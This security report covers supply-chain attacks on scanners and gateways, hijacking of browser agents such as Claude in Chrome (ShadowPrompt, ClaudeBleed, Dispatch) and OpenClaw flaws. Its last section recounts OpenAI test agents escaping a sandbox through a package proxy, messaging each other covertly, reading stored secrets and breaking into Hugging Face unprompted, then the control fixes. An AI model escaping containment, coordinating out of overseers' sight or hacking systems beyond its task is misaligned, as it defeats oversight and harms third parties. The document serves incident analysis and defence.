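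Buying monitors from different companies does not make them independent. On March 23, malicious code appeared in KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx. According to The Hacker News, Checkmarx said that attackers had used credentials stolen through Trivy to access its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. A customer who ran both scanners as a check on each other could have had two compromised monitors within four days. Using different methods helps scanners find different problems, as the disagreement among ClawHub's skill scanners suggested, but it doesn't protect a pipeline where either scanner can read the same keys.

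Read-only access, a common recommendation for monitors, would not have protected LiteLLM's publishing token. It would have kept a compromised scanner from changing the code it was checking, but Trivy's malware only had to read the token, which the attackers then used from elsewhere. A scanner should therefore run in an environment that contains the software under inspection and no credentials. LiteLLM's developers adopted this design after the attack, separating security scans from tests and from publishing.

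Limiting outbound network connections would have added some protection. The malware first tried to send the data it collected to an address that resembled Aqua's, and a rule that allowed only known addresses would have blocked that connection. If that failed, it would upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Such a rule might not have stopped this, because many build systems have to allow connections to GitHub. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) recommends watching for unexpected connections from build machines and limiting what each credential permits.

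A gateway is harder to isolate because it can't work without the model keys. The company can still keep cloud and database keys off the machine that runs the gateway, and give each application its own model key with a spending limit so that a thief gets less from each one.

Logs should be stored where the monitored system cannot change them, and the FBI advises companies to collect them centrally and keep them for investigations. The Trivy attack shows why, because the attackers made the project's visible history look normal by copying the original authors' names and dates onto altered versions of trivy-action. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua's investigators identified the forgeries from missing signatures and impossible dates, and used an audit log to establish when the attack began.

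A compromised gateway could send false entries to a log even if the log is protected from later changes. To detect them, the company would need a second source, such as the model provider's own usage records, and could compare the number of calls in each. The same kind of check would have revealed the extra recipient in the postmark-mcp case. Comparing call counts might miss a gateway that reported every call but also copied the contents.

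Pinning an exact commit hash instead of a version label protected some of Trivy's users. But versions of trivy-action from before April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its label, so a company that had pinned one of them could still receive malicious code through setup-trivy. Aqua says its commercial product was unaffected, because it has separate build systems and adopts new versions of Trivy only after a delay and a security review.

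### Replacing credentials after a breach

The February theft would probably have done far less damage if Aqua had revoked every affected credential before issuing new ones. Revoking everything at once can stop builds and releases until the new credentials are in place, but replacing them gradually may let an attacker who still has one working token read the replacements. Cline had made a simpler mistake a few weeks earlier when it deleted the wrong token. Both companies told users they had dealt with the problem while an attacker still had access.

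Victims of a compromised monitor face the same task on a larger scale. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) advises organisations to assume that every secret an affected program could reach has been exposed, and to replace it immediately. A copied key works until its owner revokes it, even if the program has been removed. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the attack, and SOCRadar found someone offering the campaign's data for sale on Telegram.

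After the March attack, LiteLLM switched to short-lived credentials by adopting trusted publishing on PyPI. But attackers compromised the project again in October 2026. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 stole cloud credentials and the keys to model accounts. The attackers also compromised the project's container images, which the March attack had not affected.

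Arghire (2026) explains in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers had stolen GitHub sign-in tokens and used them to both submit and approve the malicious releases. Separating the scanner from the publishing step does not protect against someone who can act as the developers. An approval is a second check only if the attacker cannot get the approver's credentials. Requiring a physical security key for each approval would probably have made the October attack harder, since a stolen sign-in token would not have been enough.

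## Browser extensions and agents that act in the browser

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in October used stolen sign-in tokens to act as its developers. A browser keeps similar tokens for every site its user is logged in to, so that the user doesn't have to type a password on each page. Extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, can often use those logins.

### What an extension can read and do

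When someone installs an extension, Chrome lists the access it requests. A spelling checker may request permission to read and change data on all websites, since people may write on any of them. With that access, it can read and alter whatever a page displays, fill in forms and click buttons. If the user is logged in, the website generally can't distinguish these actions from the user's own.

An extension's permission lasts until the user withdraws it or removes the extension. If it covers all websites, it includes sites the user starts using later, such as a new bank's. It also carries over to new versions of the extension, which Chrome installs automatically. Chrome prompts the user again only if an update needs access that calls for a new warning, so an extension that can already read every page can start copying those pages without a prompt.

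In December 2024, attackers used this route against Cyberhaven, a company whose browser extension monitors whether employees leak company data. According to Cyberhaven, an employee followed a link in an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and authorised an outside application to manage the company's extensions. The attackers did not need the employee's password, and two-factor login did not stop them. They published an altered version of the extension, which passed the store's review and reached browsers by automatic update for about 25 hours over Christmas. The extension had around 400,000 users. The added code collected login cookies, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts. Researchers soon found similar code in more than 30 other extensions.

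Since 2025, Google has let developers have the store reject any new version that isn't signed with their own private key. This would have stopped an attacker who had access to Cyberhaven's store account but not to the key. The check is optional, and it doesn't help if the developer turns malicious or sells the extension. Chrome has also retired an older extension format that let extensions run code downloaded after review. That change would not have prevented the Cyberhaven attack, because the malicious code was in the package that the store approved.

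### An agent with the user's logins

An AI agent in the browser needs broad access to be useful. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension lets Claude read pages, type, click and fill in forms "using your existing logins". This lets it work with internal dashboards and vendor portals that have no connector.

The bookkeeper's email connector had its own credential, which the company could restrict to one recipient. If the bookkeeper gives the Friday task to a browser agent instead, the agent works in a browser that may also be logged in to the company's bank and payroll. The agent has the bookkeeper's rights on those websites because it uses the bookkeeper's session. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that the damage therefore depends on who the user is, and would be worse for a financial officer or a security engineer.

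According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages, whatever the user has approved. Users can give a whole website standing permission by choosing "Always allow actions on this site", but Claude still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. The newer side panel has the same kind of automated check as Claude Code, which is on by default, but users can switch off both the check and the permission prompts.

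Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data. This seems to conflict with an announcement that recommends the extension for internal dashboards. The safety page also suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, which is more practical. The bookkeeper could keep one profile logged in only to the invoice portal and let the agent work there.

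### ShadowPrompt: any website could give Claude orders

These limits depend on Claude's instructions coming from the user. In December 2025, a researcher at Koi, the company that caught postmark-mcp, found that any website the user visited could send Claude instructions. Koi named the flaw ShadowPrompt.

Anthropic's extension accepted tasks from the company's website, claude.ai, so that the site could demonstrate the product to new users. It also accepted tasks from every subdomain, meaning any address ending in .claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from bots, supplied by an outside company, Arkose Labs. An outdated copy of the CAPTCHA was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, a common weakness that lets an outsider run code as part of someone else's page. Code running there could send Claude a task, and the extension treated it as the user's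 request.

The extension's allowlist thus covered a supplier that its users had probably never heard of. According to Koi, an attacker could have read files in Google Drive, exported the user's conversations with Claude and sent emails in the user's name, all without a click or a permission prompt. Koi demonstrated stealing a token that gave lasting access to a Google account. It said the extension had more than three million users, though not all of them were necessarily exposed. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News (2026), which covered the disclosure in March, reported any attacks on real users.

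Koi reported the flaw on December 26, eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers. Anthropic confirmed it within a day and released a fix on January 15, 2026. From version 1.0.41, the extension accepts such messages only from the exact address claude.ai. Anthropic closed the report on January 27, then reopened it because people with older versions were still exposed to the flaw in the CAPTCHA, which Arkose Labs fixed on February 19.

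This timeline comes from Koi, and Anthropic's public pages do little to confirm it. In March, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* ended with the December 18 release, so they had no entry for the January fix. The August announcement doesn't mention the flaw either. Koi sells software that tracks companies' browser extensions, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, but it also praised Anthropic's quick response and retested the fix itself.

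According to the August announcement, no prompt injection attack from professional security testers succeeded in tests against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards on, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Those tests covered instructions hidden in web content. Anthropic's content scanners examine what Claude reads from pages, whereas ShadowPrompt's forged task arrived as a message from the user. The automated check would have compared Claude's actions with that forged request, though it might still have blocked obvious data theft.

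### A malicious extension beside Claude's

ShadowPrompt required only a web page. Researchers have since found weaknesses that an attacker can exploit only through another extension in the same browser. That extension might be malicious from the start or a legitimate one that received a malicious update, as Cyberhaven's did.

| Finding | What an attacker needs | What Anthropic's software accepted as the user | Fix |
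|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt, reported December 2025 | A web page that the user visits | Any page on a subdomain of claude.ai | Complete in February 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed, reported April 2026 | Another extension that can run code on claude.ai | Any code running on claude.ai | Partial fix on May 6 |
| Forged clicks, reported May 2026 | The same | A click made by a program | None as of July 14 |
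| Dispatch, reported May 2026 | The same, with the Dispatch feature on | Any signed-in session on claude.ai | Still open in early November |

The browser security company LayerX found ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* explains that the extension checked which website a command came from but not which program had sent it. Other extensions can add their own code to a website, so the fix for ShadowPrompt, matching the address exactly, did not help. In LayerX's tests, another extension got Claude to share private files from Google Drive, send emails and copy private source code. It could also forge the user's approval and change how buttons appeared on the page, so a harmful action looked harmless to Claude. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Anthropic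 added new approval steps in May, but that LayerX could still take over the agent in some situations. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

LayerX's test extension must be able to run code on claude.ai, and Chrome normally warns users about such access at installation. LayerX's description of the extension as needing no special permissions therefore makes the attack sound easier than it is, although people routinely grant this access to extensions that work on all websites.

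The May fix stopped other extensions from writing their own instructions for Claude and limited them to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's email, latest document or calendar. Manifold Security found that a program could still start them with a simulated click, because Claude's extension never checked that a person had clicked. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this in the July release. In the default mode at the time, the user still had to approve the task, but anyone who had turned approvals off would have seen no prompt.

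Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the problem under ClaudeBleed. The Cloud Security Alliance has since described ClaudeBleed as closed. The Hacker News found no advisory from Anthropic in July, so users have had no official account of which weaknesses remain.

An attack that starts in the browser could spread to the rest of the computer through Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program, which can run commands on the computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security in which an extension used Dispatch to have Claude install a software package. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package but installed it after another message that appeared to come from the user. Claude's approval prompts appeared on a page the extension controlled,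 so the extension could approve them itself. The researchers know of no real attacks. They say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. By early November, Anthropic had closed the feature to new users, but existing users still had access.

*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports research in which malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's browser agent and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

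A separate browser profile would help here too, because Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile. If the agent's profile has only Claude's extension, no other extension can interfere with it. A separate profile wouldn't prevent the Dispatch attack, which can start from any browser where the user is signed in to claude.ai.

### ceLLMate: checking requests instead of clicks

A separate profile limits which accounts an agent can reach, but not what it does in them. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox that restricts individual actions, even if planted text has taken over the agent.

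Such rules are hard to enforce on clicks, because a click on the same part of the screen may open an email at one time and delete it at another. When the researchers barred an agent from going directly to a website, it reached the site through a search engine. Anything an agent changes on a website eventually requires a request to the site's server, and these requests have a much clearer meaning than clicks, so ceLLMate checks them instead. The prototype is a Chrome extension and works with any browser agent.

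The website's developers first publish an "agent sitemap", a list that maps requests to named actions such as placing an order. They or another trusted party then write rules for these actions, for example that the agent may place an order of up to $50. When the user describes a task, a language model selects the fewest rules that would allow it. The model receives only the task and the available rules, so text planted on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and ceLLMate blocks any request those rules don't allow. It can also count requests, since an agent could otherwise get around a $50 limit by placing two orders for $49.

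The main security test used GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacks in an existing benchmark seldom succeeded against current models, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that acted like a completely hijacked agent. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and add an attacker's login key, among other things, while the user's task required only reading and writing comments on issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts.

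This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because the result did not depend on a model refusing anything. It is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because the test covered one website, with a sitemap the researchers wrote themselves, and every script needed an action that the rules prohibited. If the rules allow an agent to post comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what the comments contain, so an attacker could still have the agent post confidential information.

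The choice of rules may also be a weak point. Across 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, three leading models chose correctly at least 94% of the time in each category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a spending limit, they got everything right between 81% and 97% of the time. The user is supposed to catch the errors in the confirmation window, but this safeguard seems weak given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

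ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300, an increase of 7% to 15%. An agent usually spends longer waiting for its model. The larger burden falls on website developers, who would have to write the sitemaps and keep them current. If a sitemap omits an action, the user has only today's protection. Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will offer connectors soon, noting that web encryption took about two decades to spread. Sitemaps take less work than connectors, but websites would have to provide them too. The prototype also does not check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

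ceLLMate would have given only partial protection against ShadowPrompt. It treats the user's request as trustworthy, so a forged request could have led it to propose rules that suited the attacker. The user would at least have seen a confirmation window for a task they had never given, which is easier to notice than one more prompt in the middle of real work.

The prototype is not guaranteed to protect against a hostile extension, because Meng and colleagues assume that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests. They write that a user with a malicious extension "has bigger problems than prompt injection attackers". Building the checks into the browser would remove the need for that assumption, but only browser makers can do this for most users. Until then, a company can use Chrome's management settings to control which extensions its employees install.

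## Remote access to a personal agent: OpenClaw

Many personal agents have a feature like Claude's Dispatch, because tasks often continue after the owner leaves the desk. OpenAI's *Remote connections*, a guide to the programming agent Codex, says people can use a phone to start a task, correct it halfway, read the results and approve commands that the agent is waiting to run. The connection fails if the computer running the agent goes to sleep, so OpenClaw suggests running its agent on a rented server or a home desktop that stays on, and connecting to it from a laptop.

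Suppose the bookkeeper is on a train on Friday and uses a phone to ask the agent for the invoice summary. The phone sends only the request. The files, stored credentials, connectors and logged-in websites are on the office computer. Anyone else who can send requests over that connection can use them too.

### One Gateway for every tool

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and security records use all three names. Its central program, the Gateway, receives messages from chat apps and other devices, keeps the agent's settings and passes work to the tools. (A model gateway such as LiteLLM does a different job.) *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) therefore concludes that an attacker who compromises the Gateway gains access to every component it connects.

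OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that each Gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who logs in to the Gateway counts as trusted throughout it, and by default the agent runs commands on its host computer without asking. Everyone who can message an agent shares the agent's authority over its tools. OpenClaw describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

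### CVE-2026-25253: a token sent to the wrong address

Owners can control OpenClaw through a page in their browser. After they log in, the page stores a token and presents it whenever it connects to the Gateway. Until late January 2026, the page connected to any Gateway address it received, even one from a link or another website, and sent the token without asking the owner to confirm. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, explains that an attacker could collect the token this way after a single click.

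The token gave the attacker the same control as the owner, including the ability to change the agent's settings and run code on the computer. Those settings included the sandbox and the rules for using tools, so neither offered much protection against the attacker.

Keeping the Gateway off the internet did not stop the attack either. Many owners let it accept connections only from the same computer, but the owner's browser made the outgoing connection and let the attacker reach the Gateway.

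NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity 8.8 out of 10 (high). On February 3, CISA added an assessment to that record, noting that the attack had been demonstrated and would give a successful attacker total control. A day later, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) said that nobody had confirmed widespread attacks.

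Version 2026.1.29 asks the user to confirm a new Gateway address before connecting. People seldom change Gateways, so they should rarely see this prompt and may be more likely to read it than one that appears fifty times a session. Installing the update doesn't cancel a token an attacker already has. The university therefore told people who had visited untrusted sites while using an older version to replace their tokens and other credentials.

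The same kind of mistake appeared in other parts of OpenClaw. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) described a tool that could choose which Gateway address to contact. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) reported that the remote setup program saved a Gateway it had discovered on the network without asking the user to trust it. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that the model could supply an address on the same computer and OpenClaw would send its credentials there. A confirmation prompt on one page could not fix these flaws. A more general remedy would tie each credential to the Gateway that issued it, so no part of the program could send it anywhere else.

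### How many installations could strangers reach?

Several companies have counted the OpenClaw installations that answer connections from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* has the best-documented figure because the company published the search it used. Censys, which scans the whole internet, searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page and found 21,639 installations on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

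The security rating company SecurityScorecard began with a similar search. According to Techzine, the company found 24,034 installations at first and more than 40,000 by the time it finished its report. Infosecurity Magazine gives the total as 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses. A few days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much higher count from the same company.

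Two figures from March, both based on Censys data, disagree. Claw Times describes an interview in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live search and found "almost half a million", while longform.social gives a count of 63,070.

| Date in 2026 | Reachable installations | Who counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Search for the control page's title |
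| Around February 9 | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Title search, with the total rising during the study |
| February 12 | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | The company's own continuing scans |
| Late March | "Almost half a million" | Etay Maor | One live Censys search during an interview |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys | Recognising the software by how it responds |

Maor's figure is about eight times the Censys count from around the same time. A broad search may have included pages that merely mentioned OpenClaw or counted one installation several times, but Claw Times doesn't give the search terms. The Censys count is more credible because it comes with a method, though it is also second-hand. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats Maor's half-million figure, along with an estimate that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of those installations.

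Strangers who can reach an installation may still be unable to use it, since Censys found that most of those it saw required a token before showing anything. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the installations it saw, or about 25,000, as vulnerable, apparently because most ran versions older than 2026.1.29. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard believed attackers could run their own code on 12,812 installations.

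None of these counts measures exposure to CVE-2026-25253. That flaw also affected laptops that internet scans could not detect, and exploiting it required the owner to click a link, whether or not the Gateway was public.

A much smaller group, hundreds of control pages, exposed complete settings files, including the keys to other services. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) attributes this finding to the journalist Brian Krebs.

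Nobody has published a reliable count of compromised installations. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it found, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw. Censys found that at least 30% of the installations it counted were on Alibaba's cloud service. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so some of the earlier breaches may have involved a previous customer's machine.

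The sources also disagree about why so many Gateways were public. SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting that accepted connections from anywhere, while Censys wrote that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default. Both may be partly right. According to OpenClaw's security documentation as of October, an ordinary installation accepts only local connections, but the project's container images accept outside connections by default. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choices by users.

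### What remote-support software already showed

Help desks have long used remote-support programs to see and control other people's computers. CISA's *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software*, a joint advisory with the NSA and a centre that supports state and local governments, describes how criminals used such programs in 2022. They sent emails that led people to download genuine copies of ScreenConnect and AnyDesk, then used the remote connection to steal money through a refund scam.

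According to CISA's *JCDC RMM Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), remote-support software appeals to attackers because it doesn't always set off security tools, may get around a company's firewall and software rules, and leaves them little to develop themselves. A security product that blocked all such software would also stop the help desk from using it.

An agent's remote connection gives an attacker the same advantages. The program is legitimate, and its owner expects it to run commands, open files and contact outside services at odd hours. The unauthorised Cline release was similar to the 2022 pattern. It installed a copy of OpenClaw, which an antivirus scan for known malicious code would probably not have flagged.

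An intruder with remote-support software must still find the valuable files and work out how to use each program. An intruder who controls an agent can ask it to do both, and the agent's owner may already have connected it to email and cloud accounts. But agents usually keep transcripts of their tasks, which could give investigators a fuller record than a remote desktop session, provided the intruder hasn't deleted them.

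Companies can treat both kinds of software alike by listing the remote-access programs they permit and investigating any others. This would reveal an unexpected copy of OpenClaw but not a stranger using the copy that the bookkeeper installed, so the company also needs to know which devices connect to that copy and what instructions they send.

### Which defences hold up

The easiest defence is to keep the Gateway off the public internet, which protects against strangers who scan for open control pages like the ones Krebs found. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends local connections with an encrypted tunnel for personal use, and describes public access as rare and high-risk. OpenAI routes Codex connections through a relay, so the user's computer doesn't have to accept connections from the internet. However, the relay makes the user's ChatGPT account more valuable to a thief, because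 the account can now give access to the computer.

A personal agent still needs login checks on a private network. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qwmf-95r9-gx9x* (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.2.21 let some requests from a trusted network through without a token or password. An attacker who had infected one laptop on that network could have reached the agent without logging in.

Authenticating each device addresses this problem. If the bookkeeper's phone has its own key, the company can cut off the phone without affecting anyone else, and a password copied from it won't work on another machine. OpenClaw requires the owner to approve each new device that connects from elsewhere, but it can automatically approve connections from the same computer. Automatic approval is safe only if nothing hostile is running on that computer, and CVE-2026-25253 showed that a web page in the owner's browser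 can be hostile.

Short-lived credentials would have helped the people whose settings files leaked more than they would have helped victims of CVE-2026-25253. A key that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old file. But the University of Toronto notes that researchers took over a Gateway within milliseconds of a click, and an attacker that fast can change the settings before even a short-lived token expires.

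OpenClaw's runbook advises owners who open their agent to remote users to block shell commands or require approval for each one, which is much stricter than the default. Approving each command would protect the bookkeeper against a colleague's careless request or a malicious skill from a marketplace, as long as the approval prompt describes what will run. Before version 2026.2.22, the prompt might not have done so. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-29607 (GCVE-0-2026-29607)* (2026) records a flaw that let an attacker get approval for a harmless command and then run a different one.

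Approval prompts also fail if the attacker can turn them off or answer them. Someone with the owner's token could turn the prompts off in OpenClaw, and someone holding an unlocked phone with remote access to Codex could approve the commands they requested. For payments or changes to the agent's permissions, approval should therefore come from a second device or a physical security key that the remote session can't control.

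Revoking an intruder's access takes more than changing a password. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the Gateway, close outside access, and replace the credentials for the Gateway, chat accounts, and model providers. They should then check the logs and recent changes to settings, since an intruder may have left another way in. Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central way to shut down or update all its installations, so each owner has to do this alone.

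Replacing a credential may not disconnect someone who is already using it. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes this fault in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, where a device stayed connected after the owner had replaced its token. The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. By September, OpenClaw had fixed all the flaws it could act on. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises one lesson as rechecking permissions while a task is running, so that withdrawing access also stops the task.

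The company can test this before anyone loses a phone. The bookkeeper starts a long, harmless task remotely, an administrator revokes the phone's access, and they check whether the session closes and the task stops. They should also check that the phone can't reconnect and that the office computer still works normally. If the task keeps running during the test, the administrator will know to shut down the whole Gateway in a real emergency.

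## A package proxy as the way out of a test environment: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a package proxy, a service OpenAI had approved so that agents could install software. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In most of the earlier cases, an outsider exploited someone's trust in a tool, but here the agents did so themselves without being told to.

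### Why the environment had a package proxy

Agents that write or test software often need packages from registries such as npm and PyPI. An agent needs internet access to contact a registry directly, which OpenAI wanted to avoid in many of its tests. OpenAI ran each job in a separate container and sent package requests to Artifactory, a JFrog proxy that OpenAI hosted on its research network. The proxy downloaded packages from the public registries, kept copies and passed them to the agents.

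In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it chose this design to allow necessary installations with less direct outside access and to make them more reliable. Some jobs also had web access through a second controlled service, while OpenAI intended others to run without internet access or tools.

The proxy was useful only if the agents could reach it and it could reach the internet. Blocking the containers' own connections therefore left a path to the internet through the proxy, and the isolation held only as long as the proxy handled nothing but packages.

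Many jobs also logged in to the proxy with the same credential. OpenAI says it provided the credential so that agents could fetch packages, and gives no further reason. One credential is easier to set up than thousands, and OpenAI may have thought the risk was small for a service that distributed software. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) points out that the jobs ran in separate containers but looked like one user to the proxy. With a separate credential for each job, OpenAI could have cut off one agent without stopping the others and more easily traced each action to the agent responsible.

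The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk hacking, along with other deployment safeguards. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in its first public statement, on July 21. The agents also ran without the usual system prompt or automated review of their actions, and no monitor read their reasoning. Containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox and the network rules.

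Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and they broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions.

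### The warnings from May to July

From May onward, agents used the proxy to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected parts of this several times before the company stopped it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message exchange. |
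| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity made the proxy unavailable. | OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, took the proxy offline and rebuilt it. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. | OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the weak points it knew about. |
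| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | OpenAI did not notice at the time. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the proxy. | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. |

The responders on June 27 correctly identified the source of the activity and knew that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages. Perhaps the alert did not seem to require action because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, but the proxy was not a target of the test. The run continued, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so the reasons for letting the run continue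 are still unknown.

By July 5, OpenAI's staff had at least twice seen the agents exchanging messages. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not recognise that the exchange existed or why it mattered. So they repaired a compromised proxy without realising that agents had been cooperating through it.

OpenAI restarted the tests two days after taking the proxy offline. The repairs dealt with the weaknesses the responders had found, but the rebuilt proxy still connected the agents' network to the internet. Agents were online again on July 8.

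Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals with detecting the break-in. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

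On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The connection between the attack and the agents became clear only on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI described access to four accounts on four services, but reported the compromise of a whole platform only at Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) counts four compromised services, which overstates the damage outside Hugging Face.

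The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor was at risk in this case too, although the monitoring tool raised the alarm on July 19.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut research jobs off from the proxy. At first it also denied the jobs all outbound network traffic, and it later removed the proxy from that environment. It required each job to run in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system, which usually isolates a program from its host better than a container does. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking.

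JFrog has patched nine previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's models found in Artifactory, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. The patches protect other companies that run the software. For OpenAI, removing the proxy was a stronger remedy because it also protected against any undiscovered flaws. But OpenAI now has to supply any packages its agents still need in some other way, and it acknowledged in July that its stricter controls were slowing research.

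OpenAI's longer-term plan applies two separate layers of network control to high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. The plan bars these jobs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these jobs can reach. The cached-content service needs the same scrutiny, because OpenAI may allow less risky jobs to fetch live pages through it.

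OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that agents write as they work, in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the incident, uses tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may reflect hindsight, because OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this behaviour while investigating the incident.

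However, nobody stopped the run in response to the June 27 alert. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Making pausing the default is the most useful change to the response process. But the June responders might still have called their alert a false positive, since they had traced it to an authorised test. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Under such a definition, staff would have had to escalate the June alert regardless of which test it came from.

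The new process also specifies who may stop a run and who must approve its restart. OpenAI went further in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A similar requirement for tests would have made the July 7 restart harder to approve, because someone would have had to explain in writing why the agents could not get out again.

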